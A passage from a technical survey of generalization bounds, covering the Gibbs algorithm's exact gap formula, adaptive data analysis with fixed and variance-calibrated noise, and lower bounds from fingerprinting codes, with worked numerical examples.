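| Argument | Limit on $I(S;W)$ | Value in nats | Limit on expected gap | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group privacy | $2\gamma$ | 200 | $\sqrt{\gamma/n}$ | 0.1 |
| Privacy converted to KL stability | $2\gamma^2/n$ | 2 | $\gamma/n$ | 0.01 |
| Direct comparison of neighbours | $\gamma^2/(2n)$ | 0.5 | $\gamma/(2n)$ | 0.005 |
| ALKL stability with one term deleted | $\gamma^2/(8n)$ | 0.125 | $\gamma/(4n)$ | 0.0025 |

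Some proofs use more than one of these limits. *Generalization Bounds and Algorithms for Learning to Communicate over Additive Noise Channels* (2021) analyses an algorithm made of several Gibbs steps and bounds each step's contribution by the smaller of $2\gamma$ and $\gamma^2/(2n)$ nats. For losses between 0 and 1, the first limit never helps, because it is smaller only when $\gamma>4n$, where the bound on the gap exceeds 2.

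### Choosing the inverse temperature

A small $\gamma$ makes the gap small but fits the data poorly. To weigh the two effects, compare the Gibbs algorithm with one that always returns the best output $w_o$. The Gibbs algorithm minimises the penalised risk, so its expected sample risk is at most $L_\mu(w_o)+\frac1\gamma\ln\frac1{Q(w_o)}$. Adding the bound on the gap gives

$$\mathbb{E}L_\mu(W)\le L_\mu(w_o)+\frac1\gamma\ln\frac{1}{Q(w_o)}+\frac{\gamma}{4n}.$$

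The last term in Xu and Raginsky's inequality is $\gamma/(2n)$. For $k$ outputs with equal weights, they set $\gamma=2\sqrt{n\ln k}$ and state that the excess over the best risk is at most $\sqrt{(\ln k)/n}$. Their inequality gives 1.5 times this amount, but replacing the last term with $\gamma/(4n)$ gives the stated bound. With 1,000 outputs and 10,000 records, the stated bound is 0.026. Choosing the output with the lowest sample risk has a better guarantee, 0.0186.

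The Gibbs algorithm is more attractive when the list of outputs is infinite and the analyst has some idea which are promising. Xu and Raginsky give the $i$th output weight $6/(\pi^2i^2)$ and set $\gamma=\sqrt n$. The excess risk is then at most $(2\ln i_o+1)/\sqrt n$, where $i_o$ is the position of the best output. With 10,000 records, this bound is 0.01 if the best output comes first and 0.15 if it comes thousandth. For their method of adding exponential noise to the sample risks, the bound is 0.186 in the first case and vacuous in the second.

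They also treat outputs in $d$-dimensional space, where $Q$ is a normal distribution and the loss changes by at most $\rho$ times the distance between outputs. The loss need not be convex and the space can be unbounded, but the bound shrinks only as $n^{-1/4}$. For $d=10$, $\rho=1$, 10,000 records and a best output one unit from the centre of $Q$, the excess is at most 0.36.

### An exact formula for the Gibbs gap

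For the Gibbs algorithm one can replace the bound with an equality. *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Gibbs Algorithm with Symmetrized KL information* (2021) and *Information-theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm* (2022) show that

$$\mathrm{gen}=\frac{I(S;W)+L(S;W)}{\gamma},\qquad L(S;W)=D(P_S\times P_W\|P_{S,W}).$$

The second quantity is mutual information with the two distributions in reverse order, and its name, lautum information, is "mutual" spelled backwards.

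The sum $I+L$ is the average of $\ln(P_{W|S}/P_W)$ under the joint distribution minus its average when $S$ and $W$ are independent. For the Gibbs algorithm, this logarithm is $-\gamma L_S(W)$ plus terms that depend on $S$ alone or on $W$ alone. Those terms have the same average in both cases, so they cancel. The sum therefore equals $\gamma$ times the expected sample risk of an independent output, which is $\mathbb{E}L_\mu(W)$, minus the expected sample risk of the actual output, $\mathbb{E}L_S(W)$; that is, $I+L=\gamma\,(\mathbb{E}L_\mu(W)-\mathbb{E}L_S(W))$. The proof does not require the loss to be bounded.

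Wang and colleagues had found a one-record version in 2016, the equality between the gap and on-average KL-privacy for $\gamma=n$. They also derived a lower bound on the error in terms of mutual information. The exact formula gives one at once, since lautum information is never negative:

$$\mathrm{gen}\ge\frac{I(S;W)}{\gamma}\ge0.$$

So the sample risk of a Gibbs algorithm never overestimates the population risk on average, and the gap is positive whenever the output contains any information about the sample. Replacing $I(S;W)$ by its upper bound $\gamma\,\mathrm{gen}$ in $\mathrm{gen}\le\sqrt{I(S;W)/(2n)}$ and solving for the gap also gives a second proof of the $\gamma/(2n)$ bound.

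Zhu and Bu (2024), in *Information-theoretic Analysis of the Gibbs Algorithm*, study the formula for fixed $\gamma$ as $n$ grows. For bounded losses, they prove that mutual and lautum information become equal in the limit. Mutual information is then half of $\gamma\,\mathrm{gen}$, and the same calculation gives a bound of $\gamma/((4-\delta)n)$ for any $\delta>0$ and large enough $n$, which approaches $\gamma/(4n)$ as $\delta$ shrinks. The ALKL argument gives $\gamma/(4n)$ for every $n$, even when $\gamma$ grows with $n$.

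They also show that the constant 4 is the best possible. In their example, the records are coin tosses, the output is 0 or 1 with equal weights under $Q$, and the loss is 1 when the output matches the record. For a fair coin, $n\,\mathrm{gen}$ tends to $\gamma/4$. With $\gamma=100$ and $n=10{,}000$, the exact gap is about 0.0021, close to the limiting approximation $\gamma/(4n)=0.0025$. The mutual information between the output and the records is about 0.094 nats, which gives a bound of 0.0022. This is close to the exact gap, so almost all the slack in the earlier bounds came from overestimating the information.

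The general limit in their analysis shows when the gap is much smaller. The quantity $n\,\mathrm{gen}/\gamma$ tends to the variance of $\ell(W,Z)-L_\mu(W)$ over $W$, averaged over records $Z$, where $W$ is drawn from the Gibbs distribution built from the population risk instead of the sample risk. If one output is clearly better than the rest, $W$ hardly varies and the limit is close to zero. When the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the algorithm nearly always outputs the rarer side, and the gap at the same $\gamma$ and $n$ is about $3\times10^{-11}$, a difference that no bound depending only on $\gamma$ and $n$ can reflect.

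An analyst cannot compute the exact formula directly because both of its terms depend on the unknown population. Zhu and Bu say it is nearly impossible to estimate the information between the output and a large sample. They show that $I(S;W)+L(S;W)$ can be replaced by the sum of $I(W;Z_i)+L(W;Z_i)$ over single records, with an error that shrinks faster than $1/n$. This makes estimation easier, but the result is asymptotic and assumes a bounded loss and fixed $\gamma$. The exact formula also requires the output to be a true draw from the Gibbs distribution, whereas the stability arguments apply to any algorithm that meets their conditions.

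## Answering adaptive questions with noise of a fixed size

An analyst who explores a data set asks many questions and usually chooses each one after seeing the earlier answers. Bassily and colleagues model this as a game between an analyst and a mechanism, the algorithm that holds the sample. The analyst picks a population, and the mechanism receives $n$ independent records from it, which the analyst does not see. In each of $k$ rounds the analyst submits a statistical query $\psi_j$, which may depend on all the earlier answers, and the mechanism returns a number $a_j$. What counts is the error of the worst answer,

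$$\max_{j\le k}|a_j-L_\mu(\psi_j)|.$$

A guarantee has to hold for every population and every analyst, including an analyst who picks the population and so knows all the right answers. A mechanism that withstands such an analyst also withstands one who doesn't know them.

### How exact answers fail

The obvious mechanism returns the exact sample mean. This works well if the analyst fixes all $k$ queries in advance. Each sample mean is then $1/(2\sqrt n)$-subgaussian, so the expected worst error is at most $\sqrt{\ln(2k)/(2n)}$, or about 0.019 for $n = 10{,}000$ records and $k = 1{,}000$ queries.

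*Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) describes a simple adaptive analyst who does much worse. Each record consists of $k-1$ bits and a label, all independent fair coin tosses. The analyst uses the first $k-1$ queries to ask how often each bit equals the label. The true answer is always 1/2, but the sample means scatter around it with standard deviation $1/(2\sqrt n)$. The analyst keeps the bits that scored above 1/2, about half of them, and builds a classifier that predicts the label by majority vote among these bits. The analyst then uses the last query to ask for this classifier's success rate.

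On average, a bit that scored above 1/2 beat it by about $0.4/\sqrt n$, the mean of the upper half of a normal distribution with that standard deviation. On any one sample record, the number of correct votes among the $k/2$ kept bits therefore exceeds $k/4$ by about $0.2k/\sqrt n$ on average. Its standard deviation is about $0.35\sqrt k$. Dividing the first by the second gives an advantage of $\sqrt{k/(\pi n)}$ standard deviations, so the classifier's success rate on the sample is

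$$\Phi\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{k}{\pi n}}\Big)\approx\frac12+0.225\sqrt{\frac kn},$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$, and the approximation holds when $k$ is well below $n$. With 10,000 records and 1,000 queries the rate is 57.1 per cent, although the classifier is right only half the time in the population. With as many queries as records it is 71 per cent. (Smith gives 55 and 67 per cent for these two cases, which is slightly too low.) Only the last query is adaptive.

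In a version by Dwork and colleagues, the data have $d$ independent standard normal attributes, and the analyst uses the signs of the $d$ sample means to build one linear model. The model's expected score on the sample is exactly $\sqrt{2d/(\pi n)}$, but its true score is zero.

Smith also notes that two queries are enough if the mechanism returns every digit of the sample mean. The first query takes the value $(n+1)^{-i}$ on the $i$-th possible kind of record. Multiplying its exact sample mean by $n$ and writing the result in base $n+1$ gives digits that list how many times each kind occurs in the sample. The second query equals 1 on the kinds that occur in the sample and 0 on all others. Its sample mean is 1, while its population mean is close to 0 if the population has many more kinds than the sample has records and all kinds are equally likely.

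Data splitting avoids these attacks by giving each query its own part of the sample. But with 1,000 queries and 10,000 records, each query gets only ten records, and the bound on the expected worst error rises to 0.62. Answering 0.5 every time has a better guarantee, since that is never wrong by more than 0.5.

### Adding noise and auditing the worst query

Dwork and colleagues showed that independent noise on each answer does much better. The mechanism fixes a noise variance $v$ at the start and then, for each query:

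1. computes the sample mean $L_S(\psi_j)$;
2. draws $N_j$ from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $v$;
3. returns $a_j=L_S(\psi_j)+N_j$.

As before, each answer is $\kappa$-KL stable with $\kappa=1/(2n^2v)$. These stability parameters add, so the whole transcript of queries and answers is KL stable with parameter at most $k/(2n^2v)$. Any single query computed from the transcript then has an expected gap of at most $\sqrt k/(2n\sqrt v)$.

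However, the analyst needs a bound on the worst of $k$ queries, and the largest of $k$ gaps can be big even when each has a small expectation. Bassily and colleagues therefore introduce a monitor, a procedure that exists only in the proof. It takes the population and the transcript as input and finds the query $\psi_J$ with the largest error. It outputs $\psi^*=\psi_J$ if the answer was too high and $\psi^*=1-\psi_J$ if it was too low. Because the monitor has no access to the sample except through the transcript, its output is post-processing and is as stable as the transcript, so searching through $k$ queries does not increase the KL divergence.

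The worst error is then at most

$$\max_j|N_j|+\big(L_S(\psi^*)-L_\mu(\psi^*)\big),$$

because flipping the query also flips the sign of its gap. Stability limits the expectation of the second part to $\sqrt k/(2n\sqrt v)$. The first part is the largest of $2k$ normal variables, the noise terms and their negatives, so its expectation is at most $\sqrt{2v\ln(2k)}$. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}\max_j|a_j-L_\mu(\psi_j)|\le\frac{\sqrt k}{2n\sqrt v}+\sqrt{2v\ln(2k)}.$$

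### The best noise size

More noise lowers the first term and raises the second. Their product does not depend on $v$, so the sum is smallest when they are equal. This happens at

$$v=\frac{\sqrt k}{2n\sqrt{2\ln(2k)}},\qquad\text{where the bound equals}\qquad\sqrt{\frac{2\sqrt{2k\ln(2k)}}{n}}.$$

For $n=10{,}000$ and $k=1{,}000$, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.020. The two terms in the bound are each about 0.0785, so the expected worst error is at most 0.157. Solving for $n$ shows that $2\sqrt{2k\ln(2k)}/\alpha^2$ records are enough to keep the expected worst error to at most $\alpha$. For 1,000 queries and $\alpha=0.1$, that is about 24,700 records.

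The constant depends on the stability argument. The extra factor of two in Bassily and colleagues' general theorem would raise the bound from 0.157 to 0.222. Feldman and Steinke's ALKL stability halves the first term, as it did for a single noisy mean. The best standard deviation is then 0.014 and the bound is 0.111, still with noise of the same size for every query.

With noise of standard deviation 0.020, the majority-vote analyst can learn little from the first 999 answers about which bits did well on the sample, and the final classifier's success rate on the sample falls from 57.1 to 51.7 per cent. But the largest error among a thousand noisy answers is typically about 0.07, the same as the gap that the attack produced with exact answers. With a thousand queries, the noise therefore adds about as much error as it prevents against this particular analyst. However, it also provides a guarantee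 against every analyst, including the one who needs only two queries.

The noise clearly helps when there are many more queries, because its error is proportional to $k^{1/4}/\sqrt n$, up to a logarithmic factor, while the attack's gap is proportional to $\sqrt{k/n}$. Both shrink at the same rate as $n$ grows, so a larger sample alone does not change the comparison. With a million records and a million queries, the majority vote causes a gap of 0.214 if the answers are exact, while the bound for noisy answers is 0.104.

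These bounds all apply to the average over samples. A good bound on the probability of a large error requires the stronger transfer theorem for differential privacy. The noise is also larger than necessary for queries that vary little from record to record.

### Sample sizes and other kinds of question

Dwork and colleagues' analysis needed about $\sqrt k/\alpha^{2.5}$ records to answer $k$ queries to within $\alpha$, ignoring constants and logarithms. Bassily and colleagues reduced this to $\sqrt k/\alpha^2$, a tenth as many at $\alpha=0.01$. Both results hold with high probability, which is a stronger guarantee than the bound on the expected error above, although the second result depends on $k$ and $\alpha$ in the same way as that bound.

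Bassily and colleagues also extended the result to low-sensitivity queries, which are functions of the whole sample that change by at most $1/n$ when one record changes. The same noise makes each answer as stable as before, and the sharper form of the swapping argument bounds the gap of the monitor's query by the same amount, so the figure of 0.157 still applies.

In an optimisation query, the analyst submits a loss function and the mechanism returns a parameter $\theta$, such as the coefficients of a regression, whose loss should be close to the minimum. The monitor cannot compare $\theta$ with a population mean, so it outputs the function that maps any sample to the excess loss of $\theta$, which is the loss of $\theta$ minus the smallest possible loss on that sample. This function is itself a low-sensitivity query. If $\theta$ were nearly optimal on the sample but poor on the population,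 the function would have a large gap, which stability rules out. For convex losses with bounded slope over a bounded set of $d$-dimensional parameters, about $\sqrt{dk}/\alpha^2$ records suffice.

Far fewer records may be enough when the queries come in a few rounds and depend only on answers from earlier rounds. Dwork and colleagues handle $r$ rounds with about $r\ln k/\alpha^2$ records. Their mechanism divides the sample into $r$ small estimation sets and one large holdout set. It answers from the current estimation set and privately checks each answer against the holdout set. If the two disagree, it returns a noisy answer from the holdout set and moves on to the next estimation set. An analyst who asks in many rounds but rarely overfits therefore uses up few estimation sets.

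Someone who knows the number of rounds can compute an error bound before the analysis starts, an advantage that *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) stresses. But with the original constants, the holdout set alone needs about 2.9 million records for two rounds, 1,000 queries, $\alpha=0.1$ and a total failure probability of 5 per cent.

When the number of possible kinds of record, $|\mathcal X|$, is finite and known, the number of records needed can grow logarithmically with $k$. A mechanism called private multiplicative weights answers queries from a guess at the whole population. For each query, it privately checks the guess against the sample and corrects it only if it is not accurate enough. Bassily and colleagues show that about $\sqrt{\ln|\mathcal X|}\,\ln k/\alpha^3$ records suffice. However, the running time is at least proportional to $|\mathcal X|$, which makes the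 mechanism infeasible for records with a hundred yes-or-no attributes.

### Lower bounds, and a better mechanism

*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) and *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) proved limits that apply to any mechanism. If the set of possible records is large enough, answering $k$ adaptive queries to within $\alpha$ takes at least about $\sqrt k/\alpha$ records.

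The main tool is the fingerprinting code, which cryptographers devised to trace pirated copies to the people who leaked them. Here, the analyst uses the answers to identify which records are in the sample, and can then ask a query that overfits to them. A mechanism might avoid this error by using the query's values outside the sample, so the analyst encrypts the query so that each record contains the key to its own value and no other.

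Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) report in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* that in later work, answering many more than $n^2$ queries remained hard even when someone other than the analyst chose the population. This addresses the possible objection that real analysts do not hide keys in the population.

The lower bound rises to $\sqrt k/\alpha^2$ for mechanisms whose answers must be close to both the sample means and the population means. Nissim and colleagues proved this in *The Limits of Post-Selection Generalization* (2018), according to Lyu and Talwar's *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry* (2024). Adding noise of a fixed size is one such mechanism, so a better proof could not improve its dependence on $k$ and $\alpha$ by more than logarithmic factors.

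For other mechanisms, there was a gap of a factor $1/\alpha$ between the best upper and lower bounds. Lyu and Talwar hoped to close it by raising the lower bound. Instead, Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, closed it in November 2026 with a better mechanism. It needs only about

$$\frac{\sqrt k}{\alpha}+\frac1{\alpha^2}$$

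records, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, and they verified their results in the proof checker Lean. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million queries with $\alpha=0.01$ now take 110,000 records, compared with ten million before. Given the bound of Nissim and colleagues, the new mechanism cannot always stay close to the sample means. Some analysts will find queries on which the sample is misleading, and it has to answer those correctly anyway. The theorem leaves its constant and the power of its logarithm unspecified, so it gives no figure to set beside 0.157.

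| Setting | Records, ignoring constants and most logarithms | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Queries fixed in advance, exact sample means | $\ln k/\alpha^2$ | Sufficient |
| Adaptive queries, data splitting | $k/\alpha^2$ | Sufficient |
| Fixed noise, Dwork and colleagues | $\sqrt k/\alpha^{2.5}$ | Sufficient |
| Fixed noise, Bassily and colleagues | $\sqrt k/\alpha^2$ | Sufficient |
| At most $r$ rounds, Dwork and colleagues | $r\ln k/\alpha^2$ | Sufficient |
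| Finite set of possible records, Bassily and colleagues | $\sqrt{\ln\lvert\mathcal X\rvert}\,\ln k/\alpha^3$ | Sufficient |
| Newest mechanism, Gribelyuk and colleagues | $\sqrt k/\alpha+1/\alpha^2$ | Sufficient |
| Any mechanism, large set of possible records | $\sqrt k/\alpha+1/\alpha^2$ | Necessary |
| Answers also accurate on the sample, large set of possible records | $\sqrt k/\alpha^2$ | Necessary |

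Rounding answers instead of adding noise helps a little. If a mechanism rounds each sample mean to the nearest tenth, 1,000 answers carry at most $1{,}000\ln11\approx2{,}400$ nats, and the monitor argument limits the expected worst error on 10,000 records to 0.40. Cohen and colleagues prove that no deterministic mechanism can do much better in general. For constant accuracy, randomised mechanisms can answer about $n^2$ queries, but an analyst with unlimited computing power can make any deterministic mechanism fail within about $n\ln n$ queries.

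The attack works by elimination. The analyst simulates the mechanism on every possible sample and keeps a list of those consistent with the answers so far. The analyst then chooses a query for which any acceptable answer will rule out at least a tenth of the list. In the simplest case, the mechanism's answers depend only on the query's values on the sample. To find a suitable query, the analyst starts with one that is 0 almost everywhere and changes its values to 1, one point at a time. The answers have to rise from near 0 to near 1, but each change affects only the samples that contain the changed point, so at some step the list must split between low and high answers. Once the analyst has identified the sample, overfitting to it is easy. Cohen and colleagues show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, pseudorandom noise generated from the sample itself is enough against an analyst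 with realistic computing power.

### Reused test sets in practice

A prediction contest with a public leaderboard fits this setting closely. Each submission is a statistical query for a predictor's error on the hidden test set, and the organisers answer with the sample mean. The majority-vote attack works here too. Smith cites Blum and Hardt's observation that an entrant can climb a leaderboard using only its feedback, without consulting the training data.

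In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs and colleagues compared scores on the reused and final test sets in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. This is more reassuring than the picture Dwork and colleagues drew from individual contests in 2014. But the entrants were people trying to build good models in older contests, so the result is weak evidence about an automated search that submits thousands of variants and keeps whatever raises the score.

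One reason for the difference, according to the theory, is that submitting a thousand models and keeping the best produces an expected gap of at most 0.019 on 10,000 test records, and less if the models make similar errors. To reach a gap of 0.071, an analyst has to deliberately combine a thousand weak chance patterns into one classifier. For a contest of this size, noise with a standard deviation of 0.020 on every score would not be worth adding unless the organisers expected such an attack, because it would often reverse the order of two models whose true accuracies differ by a percentage point.

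## Scaling the noise to the variance of each question

Suppose two models in a prediction contest disagree on 3 per cent of records, and one is more accurate by a percentage point. On 10,000 test records, the difference between their sample accuracies has a standard deviation of 0.0017, so exact scores would almost always rank them correctly. Adding noise with a fixed standard deviation of 0.020 to each score reduces the probability of a correct ranking to 64 per cent.

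Fixed noise is this large because its size depends on a query's range, so even an almost constant function gets the full amount. The problem is worst for rare features. If one record in a thousand has some feature, the sample share typically differs from the true share by 0.0003, but the noise is more than sixty times that error and twenty times the share itself. Feldman and Steinke mention both differences between candidate predictors and sparse input features as common cases in which the variance is far below what the range allows.

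Let $V_\mu(\psi)$ be the variance of $\psi(Z)$ in the population, $\mathrm{sd}(\psi)$ its square root, and $V_S(\psi)$ the variance of $\psi$ over the records in the sample. If $\psi(Z)$ equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, then $V_\mu(\psi) = p(1-p)$. The sample mean of a query fixed in advance has standard deviation $\mathrm{sd}(\psi)/\sqrt n$, so the natural aim for adaptive queries is an error that is also proportional to $\mathrm{sd}(\psi)$.

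### The algorithm

Feldman and Steinke's algorithm still adds normal noise to the sample mean, but recalculates the variance of the noise for every query. It fixes two numbers $t$ and $T$ at the start. For each query $\psi_j$ it then:

1. computes the sample mean $L_S(\psi_j)$ and the sample variance $V_S(\psi_j)=\frac1n\sum_i\big(\psi_j(Z_i)-L_S(\psi_j)\big)^2$;
2. draws $\xi_j$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1;
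3. returns
$$a_j=L_S(\psi_j)+\xi_j\sqrt{\max\Big\{\frac{V_S(\psi_j)}{t},\ \frac1T\Big\}}.$$

A large $t$ means little noise, but also more information about the sample in each answer. For $k$ queries they set

$$t=n\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2k)}{k}},\qquad T=\frac{n^2}{k}.$$

With 10,000 records and 1,000 queries, $t$ is about 1,233 and $T$ is 100,000. A balanced query, which equals 1 on half the records, gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.014. The standard deviation is never less than 0.0032, and it takes this value whenever the sample variance is below $t/T\approx0.0123$, for example when fewer than about 1.2 per cent of the records have the feature being queried.

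The floor $1/T$ is needed for queries that barely vary. Without it, the algorithm would add no noise to a query that takes the same value on every record in the sample. An analyst could then learn whether the sample contains a possible record $z$ by asking a single query that equals 1 on $z$ and 0 on everything else. The answer is exactly 0 if $z$ is not in the sample and almost certainly nonzero if it is. The KL divergence is infinite in this case, because removing $z$ shrinks the output distribution to a single point.

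An analyst can compare the two models in the contest by asking for the mean of $\tfrac12+\tfrac12(\ell_2-\ell_1)$, where $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the models' 0-or-1 errors on a record. This query has a variance of about 0.0075, so it gets the minimum noise, which is 0.0063 on the difference in accuracy. The better model now ranks higher 94 per cent of the time.

### The cost of one answer

The algorithm's stability rests on a calculation for a single query. Fix a sample and a query $\psi$. Let $m$ and $V$ be the sample mean and variance, and $v=\max\{V/t,1/T\}$ the variance of the noise. Let $m_i$, $V_i$ and $v_i$ be the same quantities after removing record $i$. The formula for two normal distributions with different variances gives the divergence between the answer with record $i$ and the answer without it:

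$$\frac{(m-m_i)^2}{2v_i}+\frac12\Big(\frac{v}{v_i}-1-\ln\frac{v}{v_i}\Big).$$

A record can therefore reveal itself by shifting the centre of the answer or by changing the amount of noise.

As in the ALKL analysis of fixed noise, the average of $(m-m_i)^2$ over the records equals $V/(n-1)^2$. The noise variance is now at least $V/t$, and $v_i$ is almost equal to $v$. Dividing by $2v$ therefore cancels $V$, and the shift from $m$ to $m_i$ adds at most about $t/(2n^2)$ to the KL divergence on average. If a query varies more from record to record, its average changes more when one record is removed, but its noise variance is also proportionally larger.

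The change in the amount of noise takes a little more work. Some algebra gives

$$V-V_i=\frac{1}{n-1}\Big(\frac{n}{n-1}(\psi(z_i)-m)^2-V\Big).$$

Since $(\psi(z_i)-m)^2$ is at most 1, squaring it does not increase it, so the average of $(V-V_i)^2$ is at most about $V/n^2$. For a ratio $x$ close to 1, $x-1-\ln x$ is about $(x-1)^2/2$, so this part of the divergence is at most about $(V-V_i)^2/(4t^2v^2)$. Because $v$ is at least $V/t$ and at least the floor $1/T$, $v^2$ is at least $V/(tT)$. The variance $V$ cancels again, so this part of the divergence is at most about $T/(4tn^2)$ on average. Without the floor, $T$ would be infinite and so would this bound.

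Together, one answer costs about

$$\frac1{n^2}\Big(\frac t2+\frac{T}{4t}\Big),$$

where the bracket is $617+20$ in the example. Feldman and Steinke round the total up to $t/n^2$, or 0.0000123, and prove this bound with all the small corrections included for $n\ge20$ and $T\le\min\{t^2,tn/10\}$. Almost the whole cost comes from the shift in the centre, since removing one record changes the noise variance by less than 1 per cent.

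The proof relies on few properties of statistical queries. Feldman and Steinke point out that the centre and the variance could be other statistics, provided the average squared change in each from removing one record is at most of order $V/n^2$. Laplace noise, which has heavier tails, would also work with slightly different constants.

### Where the proof needs the average over records

The identity for the squared shifts holds only on average, and the shift for a single record can be far larger. For example, if a query equals 1 on one record in the sample and 0 on the other 9,999, removing that record moves the mean by 0.0001, and the noise variance is at its floor of 0.00001. The divergence is therefore $T/(2n^2)=1/(2k)=0.0005$, about forty times the amount permitted per answer. Averaged over all the records, the divergence is only 0.00000005.

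An analyst who asks this query $k$ times raises the divergence for that one record to 1/2, however large the sample is. The best worst-case constant $\kappa$ for the whole session is therefore at least 1/2. This makes the bound $\sqrt{\kappa/2}$ on the gap at least 0.5, so always answering 0.5 would do just as well. The same floor makes the algorithm differentially private, but only with $\varepsilon$ of order $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}$, which is too large to give a useful error bound.

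ALKL stability averages over the records in just the way the proof requires, and its constants add up over adaptive queries. The whole transcript is therefore ALKL stable with constant

$$\frac{kt}{n^2}=\tau^2,\qquad\text{where}\qquad\tau=\sqrt{\frac{\sqrt{2k\ln(2k)}}{n}}.$$

In the example $\tau\approx0.111$ and $\tau^2\approx0.0123$. The transcript contains at most $n\tau^2\approx123$ nats of information about the sample.

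### An error bound that depends on the variance

For functions between 0 and 1, the usual mutual-information bound turns 123 nats into an expected gap of at most 0.079, whatever the variance of the query. To do better, Feldman and Steinke divide the gap by the query's standard deviation before applying the Donsker–Varadhan formula. Let $\psi$ be a query computed from the transcript, and let

$$G=\frac{L_S(\psi)-L_\mu(\psi)}{\max\{\mathrm{sd}(\psi),\tau\}}.$$

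Let $\bar G$ be the same expression for a query that is independent of the sample. Then, for every $\lambda>0$,

$$\mathbb{E}G\le\frac1\lambda\Big(n\tau^2+\ln\mathbb{E}e^{\lambda\bar G}\Big).$$

For a fixed query, $\bar G$ is the average of $n$ independent terms. Each term $Y$ has mean 0, variance at most 1 and absolute value at most $1/\tau$. This implies $|Y|^j\le Y^2/\tau^{j-2}$ for $j\ge2$, so expanding the exponential gives, for $0\le r\le\tau$,

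$$\mathbb{E}e^{rY}\le1+\tau^2\Big(e^{r/\tau}-1-\frac r\tau\Big)\le e^{r^2}.$$

The last step uses $e^x-1-x\le x^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1. With $r=\lambda/n$, the $n$ terms together contribute at most $\lambda^2/n$ to the logarithm. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}G\le\frac{n\tau^2}{\lambda}+\frac\lambda n,$$

and choosing $\lambda=n\tau$, the largest value the restriction on $r$ permits, gives $\mathbb{E}G\le2\tau$.

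Using the variance makes the restriction on $r$ necessary. A feature with probability 0.001 has a standard deviation of 0.032, so a record that has the feature lies more than thirty standard deviations from the mean. Such a variable is not subgaussian at the scale of its own standard deviation. Replacing very small standard deviations by $\tau$ limits how large these deviations can be relative to the scale used.

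There is one more way for the analyst to cause trouble. The noise depends on the sample variance, while the aim is an error in proportion to the population standard deviation. An adaptive analyst might find a query whose sample variance is unusually high and so receive extra noise. The same kind of argument limits the damage:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\frac{V_S(\psi)}{\max\{V_\mu(\psi),\tau^2\}}\le3.$$

To cover all $k$ queries at once, the monitor from the fixed-noise proof now picks the query with the largest error relative to $\max\{\mathrm{sd}(\psi_j),\tau\}$, and flips it as before if the answer was too low. Its relative gap is at most $2\tau$ on average, by the bound on $G$. Its noise may be correlated with its sample variance, since the monitor selects for both. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality separates them. The largest $\xi_j^2$ averages at most $2\ln(2k)$, and the sample variance, with the floor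 included, is inflated by a factor of at most 4 on average. The relative noise is therefore at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2k)\times4}{t}}=2\tau.$$

Adding the two parts and dividing by $\tau$ gives the main theorem. For $n,k\ge20$, every population and every analyst,

$$\mathbb{E}\max_{j\le k}\frac{|a_j-L_\mu(\psi_j)|}{\max\{\tau\,\mathrm{sd}(\psi_j),\ \tau^2\}}\le4.$$

Up to constant and logarithmic factors, each answer is as accurate as the mean of $n/\sqrt k$ fresh records. In the example, that is 316 records per query, compared with ten if the analyst splits the data.

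### The guarantee in numbers

If all 1,000 queries have the same standard deviation, the theorem limits the expected worst error to $4\tau$ times that standard deviation, or to $4\tau^2$ if the standard deviation is below $\tau$. The figures below are for 10,000 records and functions that equal 0 or 1.

| Share of records where the query equals 1 | Standard deviation of the query | Standard deviation of the noise | Limit on the expected worst error |
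|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.0142 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 0.0114 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 0.0085 | 0.13 |
| 5% | 0.218 | 0.0062 | 0.097 |
| 1% | 0.099 | 0.0032 | 0.049 |
| 0.1% | 0.032 | 0.0032 | 0.049 |

For fixed noise, worst-case KL stability gives a limit of 0.157 for every query. The calibrated algorithm's limit is lower when the share is below about 15 per cent or above about 85 per cent, and higher in between.

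The balanced query does worse even though its noise is smaller, at 0.0142 rather than 0.020. A noise of 0.0142 is exactly the best size for fixed noise under ALKL stability, where the limit was 0.111. The calibrated theorem gives twice that limit because its proof is looser for balanced queries. The proof rounds the stability parameter of each answer up from about $t/(2n^2)$ to $t/n^2$, and its variance-sensitive bound loses another factor of $\sqrt2$ compared with the subgaussian one. Together these double the limit on the gap. The proof also doubles the limit on the noise to allow for an inflated sample variance, but a balanced query's variance is already at 1/4, the maximum for a function between 0 and 1.

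Analysing the same algorithm a second time with the ordinary range-based bound avoids these losses. The transcript's ALKL constant is actually about 0.0064, so the expected gap of the worst query is at most 0.057. The noise has a standard deviation of at most 0.0142, so its largest value is at most 0.056 on average. The expected worst error is therefore at most about 0.112 for any mixture of queries, and the better limits for rare features still hold. Switching from fixed to calibrated noise loses almost nothing on balanced queries.

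The error guarantee for rare features is weaker than it looks. If a feature occurs in 1 per cent of records, always answering 0 gives an error of 0.01, well below the guaranteed 0.049. The guarantee still has some value because the analyst does not know in advance that the feature is rare, but it gives little information about how rare the feature is. Lowering the guaranteed error to 0.01 for such features takes about 195,000 records, compared with about 2.5 million for fixed noise with the worst-case KL analysis.

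The theorem also bounds only an average. Markov's inequality gives bounds that hold with probability 90 per cent, but they are ten times as large, at 0.49 for the rarest features and more than 1 for balanced queries. Feldman and Steinke left a direct high-probability analysis of their algorithm as an open problem.

### The stable median

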